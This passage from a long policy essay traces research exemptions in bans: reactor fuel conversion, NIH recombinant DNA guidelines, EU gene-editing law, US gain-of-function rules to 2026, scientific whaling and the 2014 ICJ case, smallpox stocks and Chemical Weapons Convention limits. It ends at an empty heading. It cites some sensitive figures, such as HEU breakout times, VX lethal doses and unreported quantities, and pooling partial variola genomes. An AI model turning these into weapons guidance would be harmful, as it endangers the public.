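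Conversion to low-enriched fuel removes the shortcut that tempted Iraq. A government that seizes this fuel needs a working enrichment plant as well as a chemistry laboratory to make a bomb, and the IAEA's estimate of the time required rises from weeks to between three and twelve months. The government also needs three times as much uranium-235 to reach a significant quantity. The additional uranium-238 in the core breeds more plutonium, but the amounts are minor in most research reactors. Conversion restores a version of the limit in the first export agreements, and it works the same way whatever the owner's intentions are.

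Many reactor operators disliked conversion. A converted core usually produces somewhat fewer neutrons, relicensing takes years, and a physicist in Delft or Sydney could reasonably doubt that the change would prevent any weapons programme. As long as the United States kept selling the old fuel, it was easiest to wait.

Congress restricted exports of highly enriched uranium in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, through an amendment by Charles Schumer, then a congressman from New York. The amendment permits exports for research reactors and isotope production only if no low-enriched fuel or target will work in that reactor, the recipient promises to switch when one becomes available, and the United States is actively developing a replacement. A promise of peaceful use is no longer enough, and the research exemption now lasts only until a suitable low-enriched fuel or target is developed.

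The restriction did not bind other suppliers, and Germany bought fuel enriched to about 93% from Russia for a new research reactor that opened near Munich in 2004. Congress loosened the rule in 2005 for companies in five countries that used the uranium to make medical isotopes, after the industry warned of shortages. In 2012 it passed a law to phase those exports out.

By the mid-2020s, the American agency in charge of conversion counted more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants worldwide that had stopped using highly enriched uranium. About 70 had switched to low-enriched fuel, and the others had closed. Those still using highly enriched uranium are among the hardest to convert. They include several high-performance reactors in the United States, which run on weapons-grade uranium while engineers work on a denser fuel.

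## Genetic engineering, 1974–2026: containment levels lowered, then raised for some viruses

Low-enriched fuel limits what a research reactor can contribute to a weapon, whatever its owner intends. Biologists tried a similar precaution in 1976, when new American rules required many early genetic engineering experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

The rules concerned recombinant DNA, a technique for moving genes between species. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the basic experiment. A researcher takes a small loop of DNA, called a plasmid, out of a bacterium, cuts it open with an enzyme, lets it join with a fragment of DNA from a fly, a frog or a person, and puts it back into a bacterium. Whenever that bacterium divides, it also copies the foreign fragment. The fragment is usually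 one gene or less, among the thousands the bacterium already has. A bacterium given the gene for human insulin can make insulin. In the early 1970s biologists worried that a bacterium given other genes might make a toxin, or carry a tumour virus into the human gut.

### From a letter to a set of rules

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American scientists asked colleagues everywhere, in a published letter, to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. The scientists also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee that would write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting.

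That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 participants from 15 countries. They ended the moratorium for most experiments and recommended stricter precautions for experiments suspected to be more dangerous. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met the day after the conference ended. NIH announced its Guidelines on 23 June 1976, after a year and a half of intensive work, according to the biochemist Maxine Singer. The Guidelines set stricter conditions than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH noted in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

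The Guidelines combined physical barriers with weakened bacteria:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice, as in a hospital's diagnostic laboratory |
| P2 | Adds safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Adds an inward air flow through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports, with further barriers around them |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of a gut bacterium, with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA |
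| EK2 | K-12 weakened further, for example so that it needs nutrients rare in nature, with data showing that at most one cell in 100 million passes on the foreign DNA outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness tests in animals or people have confirmed |

A researcher could use a lower level of physical containment with a higher level of biological containment, or the reverse. Most experiments that put DNA from humans or other primates into E. coli K-12 needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

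The two kinds multiply. Suppose that a laboratory lets one cell in a million escape (an invented figure) and that one escaped cell in 100 million survives with its foreign DNA. A dense culture holds about a billion cells per millilitre, so 10 litres hold 10¹³ cells, and the expected number of survivors is

10¹³ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.1.

In an industrial tank of 1,000 litres it would be 10. This is roughly why the Guidelines treated cultures of more than 10 litres separately. In 1976 they ruled out such cultures if the foreign DNA was known to make something harmful, unless the RAC approved the work as a direct benefit to society. (The sum also assumes that the culture stays pure. A hardier bacterium that got into the tank might pick up the plasmid.)

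The Guidelines also prohibited some experiments at any level of containment. NIH-funded researchers could not clone DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, clone genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, make plant diseases more virulent, or spread drug resistance where it might make a treatment ineffective. They could not release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment either.

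The Guidelines were, overall, a system of tiered licensing in which a scientist's motives hardly mattered. But the ban on release and the volume limit kept the technique out of farms and made it awkward to use in factories, so for a few years the Guidelines worked much like a research-only exemption.

The NIH rules on recombinant DNA were binding only on people who received federal money. Other federal agencies adopted them, but none of the 16 bills on recombinant DNA that members of Congress introduced in 1977 reached the floor of either house. Private companies could therefore ignore the rules, although most chose not to. By 1983, some 51 companies had registered their safety committees with NIH.

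Even scientists with grants did not always comply. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles put recombinant DNA into bone marrow cells of two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. NIH later took away some of his funding. Neither case caused an outbreak, but Cline's experiment shows how easily a determined researcher could take the technique abroad.

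### The relaxations, 1978–1983

Work on loosening the Guidelines began within a year of their publication. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists the main revisions up to the spring of 1982. She puts the share of all studies that used K-12 at about 80%, which gives an idea of how much each one freed:

| Revision | Main changes | Experiments affected |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment in general, and full exemption for the classes that NIH judged least hazardous | Most covered work, with a minority exempt |
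| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments, and for many researchers notice to a local committee instead of NIH | A large part of the 80% |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for further host cells, and less notification | Mainly work outside K-12 |
| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts | Up to about 80% exempt through K-12 alone |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory, with advance review for certain experiments | Mainly the remaining fifth |

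The 80% is a ceiling, because K-12 experiments with large cultures or genes for potent toxins stayed under the rules.

The 1978 revision also changed how NIH could amend the Guidelines. Anyone could propose an amendment. NIH published it for comment at least 30 days before a public meeting of the RAC, which voted on a recommendation. The director then made the decision, and could approve the change only after finding that it posed no significant risk to health or the environment. NIH amended the Guidelines about every three months after that, so the table leaves out many small steps.

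NIH relaxed the 10-litre limit through waivers. The 1978 version of the guidelines required the NIH director's approval for certain experiments above that volume. Companies with no legal duty to seek approval still submitted proposals to make human insulin, growth hormone, somatostatin and interferon in bulk. The RAC reviewed each proposal and recommended approval. In April 1980 NIH issued standard containment recommendations for large-scale work, and in October 1982 the Food and Drug Administration approved insulin made by bacteria for sale. The restriction ended, but Tennessee Tech's *TTU Guide to the NIH Guidelines* still lists experiments with more than 10 litres of culture as a category.

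In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed going much further and turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. A working group under Susan Gottesman rejected this, and the RAC voted 17 to 3 for her version, which kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH money.

Releasing modified organisms outdoors caused more trouble. By 1983 NIH could approve releases, which it had previously had to refuse. That June it gave Steven Lindow of the University of California, Berkeley permission to spray potato plants with bacteria from which he had removed a gene that helps frost to form. The campaigner Jeremy Rifkin sued. A judge stopped the field trial in 1984, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in 1985 that NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. The spraying went ahead only in 1987, after further review. NIH had spent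 years studying whether a weak gut bacterium could make people ill, and that research was of little help in predicting how a bacterium released outdoors would behave.

### The evidence on K-12

In June 1977 NIH brought specialists to Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss the E. coli strain K-12. They heard that the strain, which laboratories had grown since the 1920s, colonises the human gut poorly. Researchers had also tried and failed to turn it into a pathogen by giving it genes that help related bacteria cause disease. According to Talbot, the experts agreed that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA "cannot" turn it into a pathogen.

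The meeting's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, sent NIH the narrower conclusion that K-12 could not be turned into an *epidemic* pathogen. This did not rule out a bacterium that makes a laboratory worker ill without spreading. At least one participant also told NIH that the meeting had not settled whether K-12 might pass its plasmids to hardier bacteria in the gut. Falmouth was good evidence against an outbreak of K-12 itself, but weaker evidence against these other dangers.

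William Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH then ran an experiment meant to approach the worst case. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very efficiently and causes tumours in newborn hamsters. Even a tiny dose makes a mouse produce antibodies, so a blood test would reveal almost any infection. Working in a P4 laboratory, they inserted the virus's complete genetic material into K-12, using plasmids and a virus that infects bacteria. They then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection and tested the animals' blood.

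They reported in *Science* in March 1979 that live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected no mice. The likely reason is that the virus needs its DNA in a closed loop, which the bacterial DNA interrupts. If the insert holds two copies end to end, a mouse cell can recombine them and cut out an intact loop. Some material with two copies did infect mice when injected, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself, but none infected mice when fed to them.

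Critics replied that the double copies had opened a route of infection that does not exist in nature. They were right, but that risk should be compared with the risk of handling the virus directly, which laboratories already did and which was much more likely to infect an animal. A better objection is that the experiment tested only one kind of accident, and not, for instance, what would happen if bacteria in somebody's gut began to produce a hormone.

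The order of events matters for the evidence test. NIH issued the first major relaxation in December 1978, three months before the polyoma papers, and did not propose its risk-assessment programme until April 1979. That relaxation therefore rested mostly on the Falmouth conference and the lack of accidents. By July 1981, when K-12 work became exempt, NIH had the polyoma results and several more years of experience. Talbot counted more than ten years of experiments and millions of clones by 1983, with no demonstrated hazard. Such a record would reveal an epidemic but might well miss a slight increase in illness among laboratory staff.

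### Industry and the choice of experts

The historian Susan Wright has argued that commercial interest and scientists' wish to avoid legislation drove the relaxation as much as the data did. She says the people NIH consulted framed the question as one about epidemics, where the answer was reassuring, and paid less attention to workers' health. Talbot is not a neutral source against this view, because he was deputy director of the NIH institute whose head had made the final decisions on the Guidelines since June 1981.

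The dates partly support Wright's argument. When the RAC drafted the first revisions in the spring of 1977, Genentech, the best known of the new biotechnology firms, was a year old and had no product. Commercial pressure is a poor explanation for those drafts, although researchers who would benefit from looser rules had plenty of influence on them. Commercial interests had grown by the time of the bigger exemptions. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living organisms, and Genentech sold shares to the public that October. The rules also mattered to companies because, although the Guidelines did not bind them, they were following them partly to keep Congress from passing a law.

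The RAC began with 14 members, all scientists. It added two laymen in 1976 and grew to 25 voting members in 1978, at least six of whom had to know about law, ethics, public health or similar fields. Scientists kept the majority, but opponents could make their case at every meeting.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board of outsiders, including a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the work under the NIH Guidelines with a few extra restrictions. This counts against the idea that only insiders found the risk acceptable, though the board endorsed the strict rules of 1976, not the later exemptions.

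The relaxation was defensible on the evidence, though commercial interest probably sped it up, especially for large cultures. Nearly fifty years of E. coli K-12 experiments without a known outbreak suggest that the decision was right, but the people who made it did not yet have that record.

### Step by step in Europe

The European Union wrote the sequence from laboratory to market into law in Directive 2001/18/EC, which governs the release of genetically modified organisms. Under the "step by step" principle in its preamble, developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each new step only if an evaluation of the earlier ones supports it.

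A company with a new insect-resistant maize would start in a closed glasshouse under the rules on contained use. For a field trial it applies under Part B of the directive to the authority of the country where it wants to plant, which normally has 90 days to answer. To sell the seed it needs consent under Part C, and its application must draw on what the research releases showed. Every member state can comment or object. Consent lasts for at most ten years, so the company has to return with monitoring results if it wants to continue. (Most food and feed uses go through a separate EU regulation with a central assessment.)

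Under this plan, access expands as evidence accumulates. The restrictions have prevented early expansion, but good evidence has rarely been enough for a crop to reach the last step. EU farmers grow just one genetically modified crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. Governments have blocked or stalled others after favourable scientific opinions, and since 2015 each country has been able to ban cultivation for reasons unrelated to safety.

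In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the directive also covers plants altered with newer gene-editing methods. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a regulation that would change this by dividing the plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities confirm that a plant qualifies, its developer would be able to skip the Part B and Part C procedures and treat it largely like an ordinary plant, though seed labels and a public database would identify it. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide cannot qualify. These and more heavily altered plants fall into category 2, which would still require authorisation and labels.

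Category 1 plants are assessed by the kind of change made to them instead of by evidence from field trials. That is reasonable if they are no riskier than conventionally bred plants, which don't go through this kind of staged release. But how much testing a plant gets now depends on the number and type of edits, so a plant in which a single edit has a surprising effect could reach the market with less scrutiny than before.

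### Viruses that research makes more dangerous

American policy became stricter, not looser, for a small group of experiments. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, but the dispute is about work that makes a pathogen deadlier or easier to catch.

The dispute began with H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, after an outcry over whether journals should print the details, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work. The pause lasted a year, during which journals published the full papers.

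Supporters of gain-of-function experiments argue that viruses mutate constantly and that only such experiments can prove a natural strain could start a pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Knowing which mutations matter helps governments decide what to watch for and which vaccines to stock. Opponents answer that an escaped virus could cause the pandemic the research was meant to prevent, and that safer methods could yield much of the same knowledge. The dispute is hard to settle with data because the United States has no single register of laboratory accidents.

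In October 2014, after a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters about the pause to 14 institutions. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted the P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight") review framework. Under this framework, a panel would weigh the risks and benefits of proposals to fund work on enhanced pathogens. No other department developed such a process. The health department did not publish the panel's assessments or report how many proposals researchers withdrew.

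People disagreed about which research the rules covered, much as they had disagreed about the meaning of "peaceful" at CIRUS. Under a 2014 NIH grant, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China put spike proteins, which help a virus attach to cells, from eight coronaviruses into another coronavirus. The resulting viruses could infect human cells. Critics thought the funding pause should have covered this work. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so no virus had become more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the later framework applied.

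A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered a replacement. According to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, he told agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern, such as China, or in countries without adequate oversight. The order also suspended federally funded domestic research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work until a new policy was ready. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virology.

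The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* followed on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. The ban applies to any pathogen, whereas the 2014 pause covered three groups of viruses. Research that only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome can still be funded if a new independent body finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research.

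In the statement *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. That is a fair description of recent policy on human viruses, but the 1976 Guidelines had already banned experiments likely to make plant diseases more virulent.

The definition covers likely results as well as aims, so a researcher cannot escape it just by professing good intentions. It still leaves much to judgement. Microbiologists routinely select drug-resistant bacteria to learn how a new antibiotic might fail, which literally confers resistance to a treatment. Whether that is forbidden depends on how much harm could follow. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis,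 which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, told the site's source that the policy could prove too lax or too strict.

Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The body was due to be set up by 18 October 2026, and guidance for institutions was due by 17 November. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance and the review system exists.

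### Why the government could tighten the rules, and for whom

Funders could still attach conditions to their grants without a new law, which is how the 1976 Guidelines were enforced. The work also involved few laboratories and no commercial product. In 1981, re-imposing P3 on every K-12 experiment would have disrupted most of molecular biology and a young drug industry, whereas the 2014 letters went to 14 institutions. This policy covers seven kinds of outcome across all pathogens and may affect many more researchers, which partly explains why it has met broader resistance than the funding pause did.

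Fear of another pandemic also helped, although the evidence about how the last one began is disputed. In December 2024 the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory or research accident, while the minority held that a natural origin was also plausible. A government does not need to settle that question before acting, since an escape could be irreversible. But experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

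The restrictions only partly cover research done without federal funding. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. A separate law covers anyone who holds pathogens or toxins on an official list, regardless of who funds the work, and 226 organisations were registered under it in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal rules generally do not cover privately funded research beyond that list.

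The 2026 policy goes a little further. A university with federal life sciences grants must check all its life sciences research, including work funded by a foundation or company, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects every year. A company without federal grants is only strongly encouraged to do the same, and warned that it might lose eligibility for future grants and contracts. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would take a new statute. On 17 November 2026, Jones Day (2026) still described rules for private work as something a government working group would explore. The policy also still permits purely computational research, even when it uses AI to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

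NIH is preparing to retire the Guidelines of 1976. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules from recombinant DNA to all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk work. The rules would then cover unmodified pathogens that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). Compliance would remain a condition of NIH funding.

The United States can refuse to fund research abroad and can require foreign partners to meet its safety standards, but it cannot stop another government from funding the work. Under the 2026 policy, a laboratory in Rotterdam could not use an NIH grant to repeat the ferret experiments, though it could still seek Dutch or European funding.

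## Treaties that forbid a thing but permit research on it: chemical weapons, smallpox virus and whaling

An international ban can cover every country that accepts it, whereas an American agency can attach conditions only to its own grants. The bans on commercial whaling, on keeping smallpox virus and on chemical weapons all make an exception for research. The whaling convention lets each government decide how many whales its researchers need. The smallpox rules confine the virus to two named laboratories, and the Chemical Weapons Convention sets limits in kilograms and grams.

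### Whaling permits

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling of 2 December 1946 created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), whose members set catch limits by a three-quarters majority. Article VIII, quoted in full in the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), lets a government give its own nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets whatever limits and conditions it "thinks fit", and whaling under the permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. Article VIII also lets the permit holder sell the meat. The IWC's Scientific Committee comments on proposed permits but cannot refuse them.

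This article mattered little while commercial whaling was legal. In 1982 the IWC voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan objected, which under the convention freed it from the ban, but withdrew the objection in 1986 under American pressure. The next season it began an Antarctic research programme called JARPA.

Japan's first plan for JARPA was to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. Japan then dropped the sperm whales, took up to 300 minkes a year for seven seasons and later raised the figure to about 400. Over 18 years the programme killed more than 6,700 minkes. Its successor, JARPA II, began in November 2005 with annual targets of 850 minkes, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks, and no end date. The Scientific Committee did not complete its final review of JARPA until December 2006, more than a year after JARPA II began. The convention did not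 require Japan to wait for that review before doubling its minke target.

### The test of 2014

Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010 over its whaling program, JARPA II. It asked the Court to adopt a four-part definition of scientific research, which included peer review and the use of lethal methods only where nothing else would work. The Court declined because the definition reflected what one of Australia's experts considered good research, and it offered no definition of its own. It accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research, so the case depended on whether the whaling was "for purposes of" that research.

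The Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It took the objectives as given, without judging their importance or whether another design would have been better. Officials could have other motives too, and Japan could sell the meat to fund research. But neither raising money nor those other motives could justify killing more whales than the research needed.

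JARPA II's objectives were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, study how the stocks were changing and improve the management of minke whales. The Court found several problems with how Japan pursued these objectives.

Japan explained its sample sizes poorly. JARPA and JARPA II had much the same subjects and methods, so it was unclear why the second programme needed twice as many minke whales. The samples of fin and humpback whales were too small, by Japan's own calculations, to yield the information it wanted. Experts for both sides agreed that Japan had not been transparent about how it set the minke sample size.

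Actual catches were mostly well below the targets. The fleet killed 853 minkes in the first season, about 450 in several later ones and 103 in 2012–13. It killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. A model of competition between the three species can hardly work without data on two of them, yet Japan never revised the objectives or the targets. Japan told the Court that the programme could produce meaningful results from much smaller catches, which helped to excuse the low catches but made it harder to explain why the minke target was still 850.

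The Court was more sympathetic on lethal methods, accepting that researchers cannot get some kinds of data from a living whale. But it found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and make more use of other techniques. Australia had done a good deal of research with such techniques. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* lists satellite tagging, biopsies, photographic identification and acoustic tracking among them.

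The scientific output was also small. By the time of the case, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. Neither addressed the programme's objectives, and both used whales from its feasibility study.

By twelve votes to four, the Court ruled that the permits did not fall under Article VIII and ordered Japan to revoke them. That April, Payne (2014) pointed out in *Australia v. Japan* that the ruling did not affect Japan's separate hunt in the North Pacific, and that Japan could start another programme if it met the convention's requirements.

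### The dissents, and Japan's departure

Judge Owada argued that the convention relies on governments to issue permits in good faith, and that Australia had to prove bad faith with hard evidence. He thought a court should not assess the design of a scientific programme. He also noted that the chair of the Scientific Committee had found some of JARPA II's data on minke whales useful. Judge Abraham objected that "for purposes of" refers to what a government is trying to do, and that the majority had not examined this. He thought the majority should have looked for an obvious mismatch between the programme's aims and its means instead of collecting doubts about it.

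Judge Bennouna pointed out that the rules Australia relied on apply to commercial whaling, and that the majority had never shown JARPA II to be commercial. The majority answered that the ban covers all whaling except genuine research and subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples. Otherwise a government could escape the ban with a hunt that was neither scientific nor profitable.

Abraham was right that the Court never established why Japan hunted whales, but this seems to be the main strength of the test, because the parties could argue over sample sizes and catch records instead of a motive nobody can inspect. Its weakness is that a government with the same motive might pass if its statistical work were better.

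Japan's next steps suggest that this was a real possibility. It took no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season, then returned with a new programme with a longer scientific justification and a target of 333 minkes a year. In October 2015 it also excluded disputes over marine living resources from its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, which made a second lawsuit much harder.

Japan stopped using the exemption when it left the whaling convention on 30 June 2019. It ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Under the exemption, its last research programmes had planned to kill more than 600 whales a year in the Antarctic and North Pacific, while its first full-year commercial quotas allowed fewer than 400.

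### Two places for smallpox virus

In 1978 smallpox virus infected Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a laboratory at the University of Birmingham. She was the last person known to have died of the disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples of the virus, called variola, or hand them over. Since the 1980s only two places have had permission to keep it. One is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other was first in Moscow and is now VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk.

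The rules on smallpox virus come from resolutions of the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, and from WHO recommendations that governments are supposed to write into their own laws. No treaty deals specifically with the virus. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids governments to turn it into a weapon but provides no inspectors.

WHO planned to destroy the two stocks in 1993 but delayed under pressure from the United States and other rich countries that wanted more research, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. In 1996 the Assembly chose June 1999 as the new date, and in 1999 it extended the deadline to 2002. In 2002 it let the two laboratories keep the virus for further research and set no new date. In 2011 the United States and Russia wanted to leave the question until 2016, but Iran led the opposition, and the Assembly agreed to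 return to it in 2014, MyJoyOnline reported. The Assembly discussed the stocks again in 2016, 2019 and 2024.

The Assembly has never abandoned destruction as a goal. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), in 2011 it reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed and said that members should agree on a date once crucial research allowed it. WHO's page for the *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* says the 2024 Assembly endorsed continued retention, with another review in 2029 or sooner. However, WHO's *Consolidated report by the Director-General* (2024) listed no resolution on smallpox among those proposed for that meeting and invited members only to note the report, so "endorsed" probably describes the general view in the discussion. WHO reported in 2025 that member states had wanted research on countermeasures to continue because it had helped in the recent outbreaks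 of mpox, a related disease.

### Who approves the research

Since 1999 the advisory committee, which has members from all WHO regions, has reviewed every project that uses live variola. In 2018 it assessed ten continuing projects, and WHO's secretariat approved them. Such research must serve public health and take place in the highest-containment laboratory of one of the two repositories. Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to grow it from DNA.

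Other laboratories may hold DNA making up as much as 20% of the variola genome. The committee proposed this limit in 2004 to widen access, and also proposed letting the two repositories insert a marker gene that glows green, as Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reported at the time. The 20% limit remains, but the ban on genetic engineering rules out the marker. The genome is about 186,000 letters long, so a laboratory may hold about 37,000 of them. The limit applies to each holder, as with the small shares of nuclear material under the American act of 1946, so five laboratories with different fifths would have the whole genome between them.

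The committee has been less definite about when the research will be finished. In 2018 most members thought that developing new vaccines no longer required live virus, except in studies already approved. Members were divided over whether diagnostic tests required it, and a majority wanted it for developing antiviral drugs. The United States had just approved the first such drug, tecovirimat, and the committee said it would be prudent to have a second that worked differently. The United States approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021. In November 2024 the committee recommended that both repositories keep looking for more drugs, after hearing that mpox had become resistant to tecovirimat in rare cases.

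Resistance is a real medical reason to want another drug. But a research stage has no natural end if each success leads to a new requirement, and critics had complained of this long before. The People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, made with two other groups, objected that approved projects kept growing in number and scope even though a major review in 2011 had found the programme close to completion.

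Synthetic biology has changed the argument. In 2016 the committee learned that researchers had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from manufactured pieces of DNA. The variola sequence is public, so someone with enough skill might do the same with smallpox. Supporters of retention say this makes drugs and vaccines more important and destruction less useful. Opponents can reply that scientists who can rebuild the virus do not need to keep it. Both points are sound, and the choice depends largely on whether one worries more about an accident at a repository or a slow response to an attack.

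### Inspections and their limits

WHO is supposed to inspect each repository every two years. According to its *Biosafety inspection reports*, it visited VECTOR in February 2019 and not again until October 2023. In the same period, it went three years between visits to CDC. The inspectors check containment and security, and have repeatedly found both sites adequate.

The United States left WHO in January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia warned in a letter (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026) that the country had lost its say in decisions about the smallpox virus stocks, and noted that CDC staff used to take part in inspections of the Russian stock. The United States still admitted WHO's inspectors to Atlanta that spring, and they found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO (2026).

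Inspectors at the two authorised sites cannot tell whether virus is kept elsewhere. In 2014 workers found 16 old vials in an American government building where nobody was supposed to have variola. Six of them held live virus, including a previously unknown strain. The vials had apparently been forgotten for decades. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, has said that the Soviet Union mass-produced smallpox virus for weapons in the 1980s, while it hosted one of the two authorised stocks.

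### Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids all toxic chemicals except those intended for permitted purposes, in types and amounts that fit those purposes. It also lists the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin, in Schedule 1. According to the *Annexure on Chemicals*, published by India's authority for the convention, the NACWC, a chemical can qualify for this list because somebody has used it as a weapon or because its structure closely resembles that of a chemical already listed.

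Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex allows Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. "Protective" covers work such as testing gas masks and antidotes against the real agent. A country may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire at most one tonne in a year. Within that ceiling, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out where production can happen:

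| Place of production | Purposes | Yearly limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "single small-scale facility", one per country | All four | The national tonne | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes, above 100 g |
| Any laboratory | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

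The treaty also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. An inspector can check much of this by measuring the vessels. A country may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, which may not pass them on, and both must normally give 30 days' notice.

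These figures make sense for preventing war between armies, since a tonne is less than a thousandth of the arsenal that Syria declared when it joined the convention. But they are far more than a murderer would need. About 10 mg of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so the 100 g that a laboratory may make without telling any inspector contains, in principle, about 10,000 lethal doses.

Inspections also address purpose more explicitly at the smaller sites. At the single small-scale facility, inspectors' stated aim is to check that the quantities are declared correctly and stay within one tonne. At the 10 kg facilities, they must also check that the amounts match what the declared purpose needs, that the site makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody diverts the chemicals to another use.

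### Two changes to the rules

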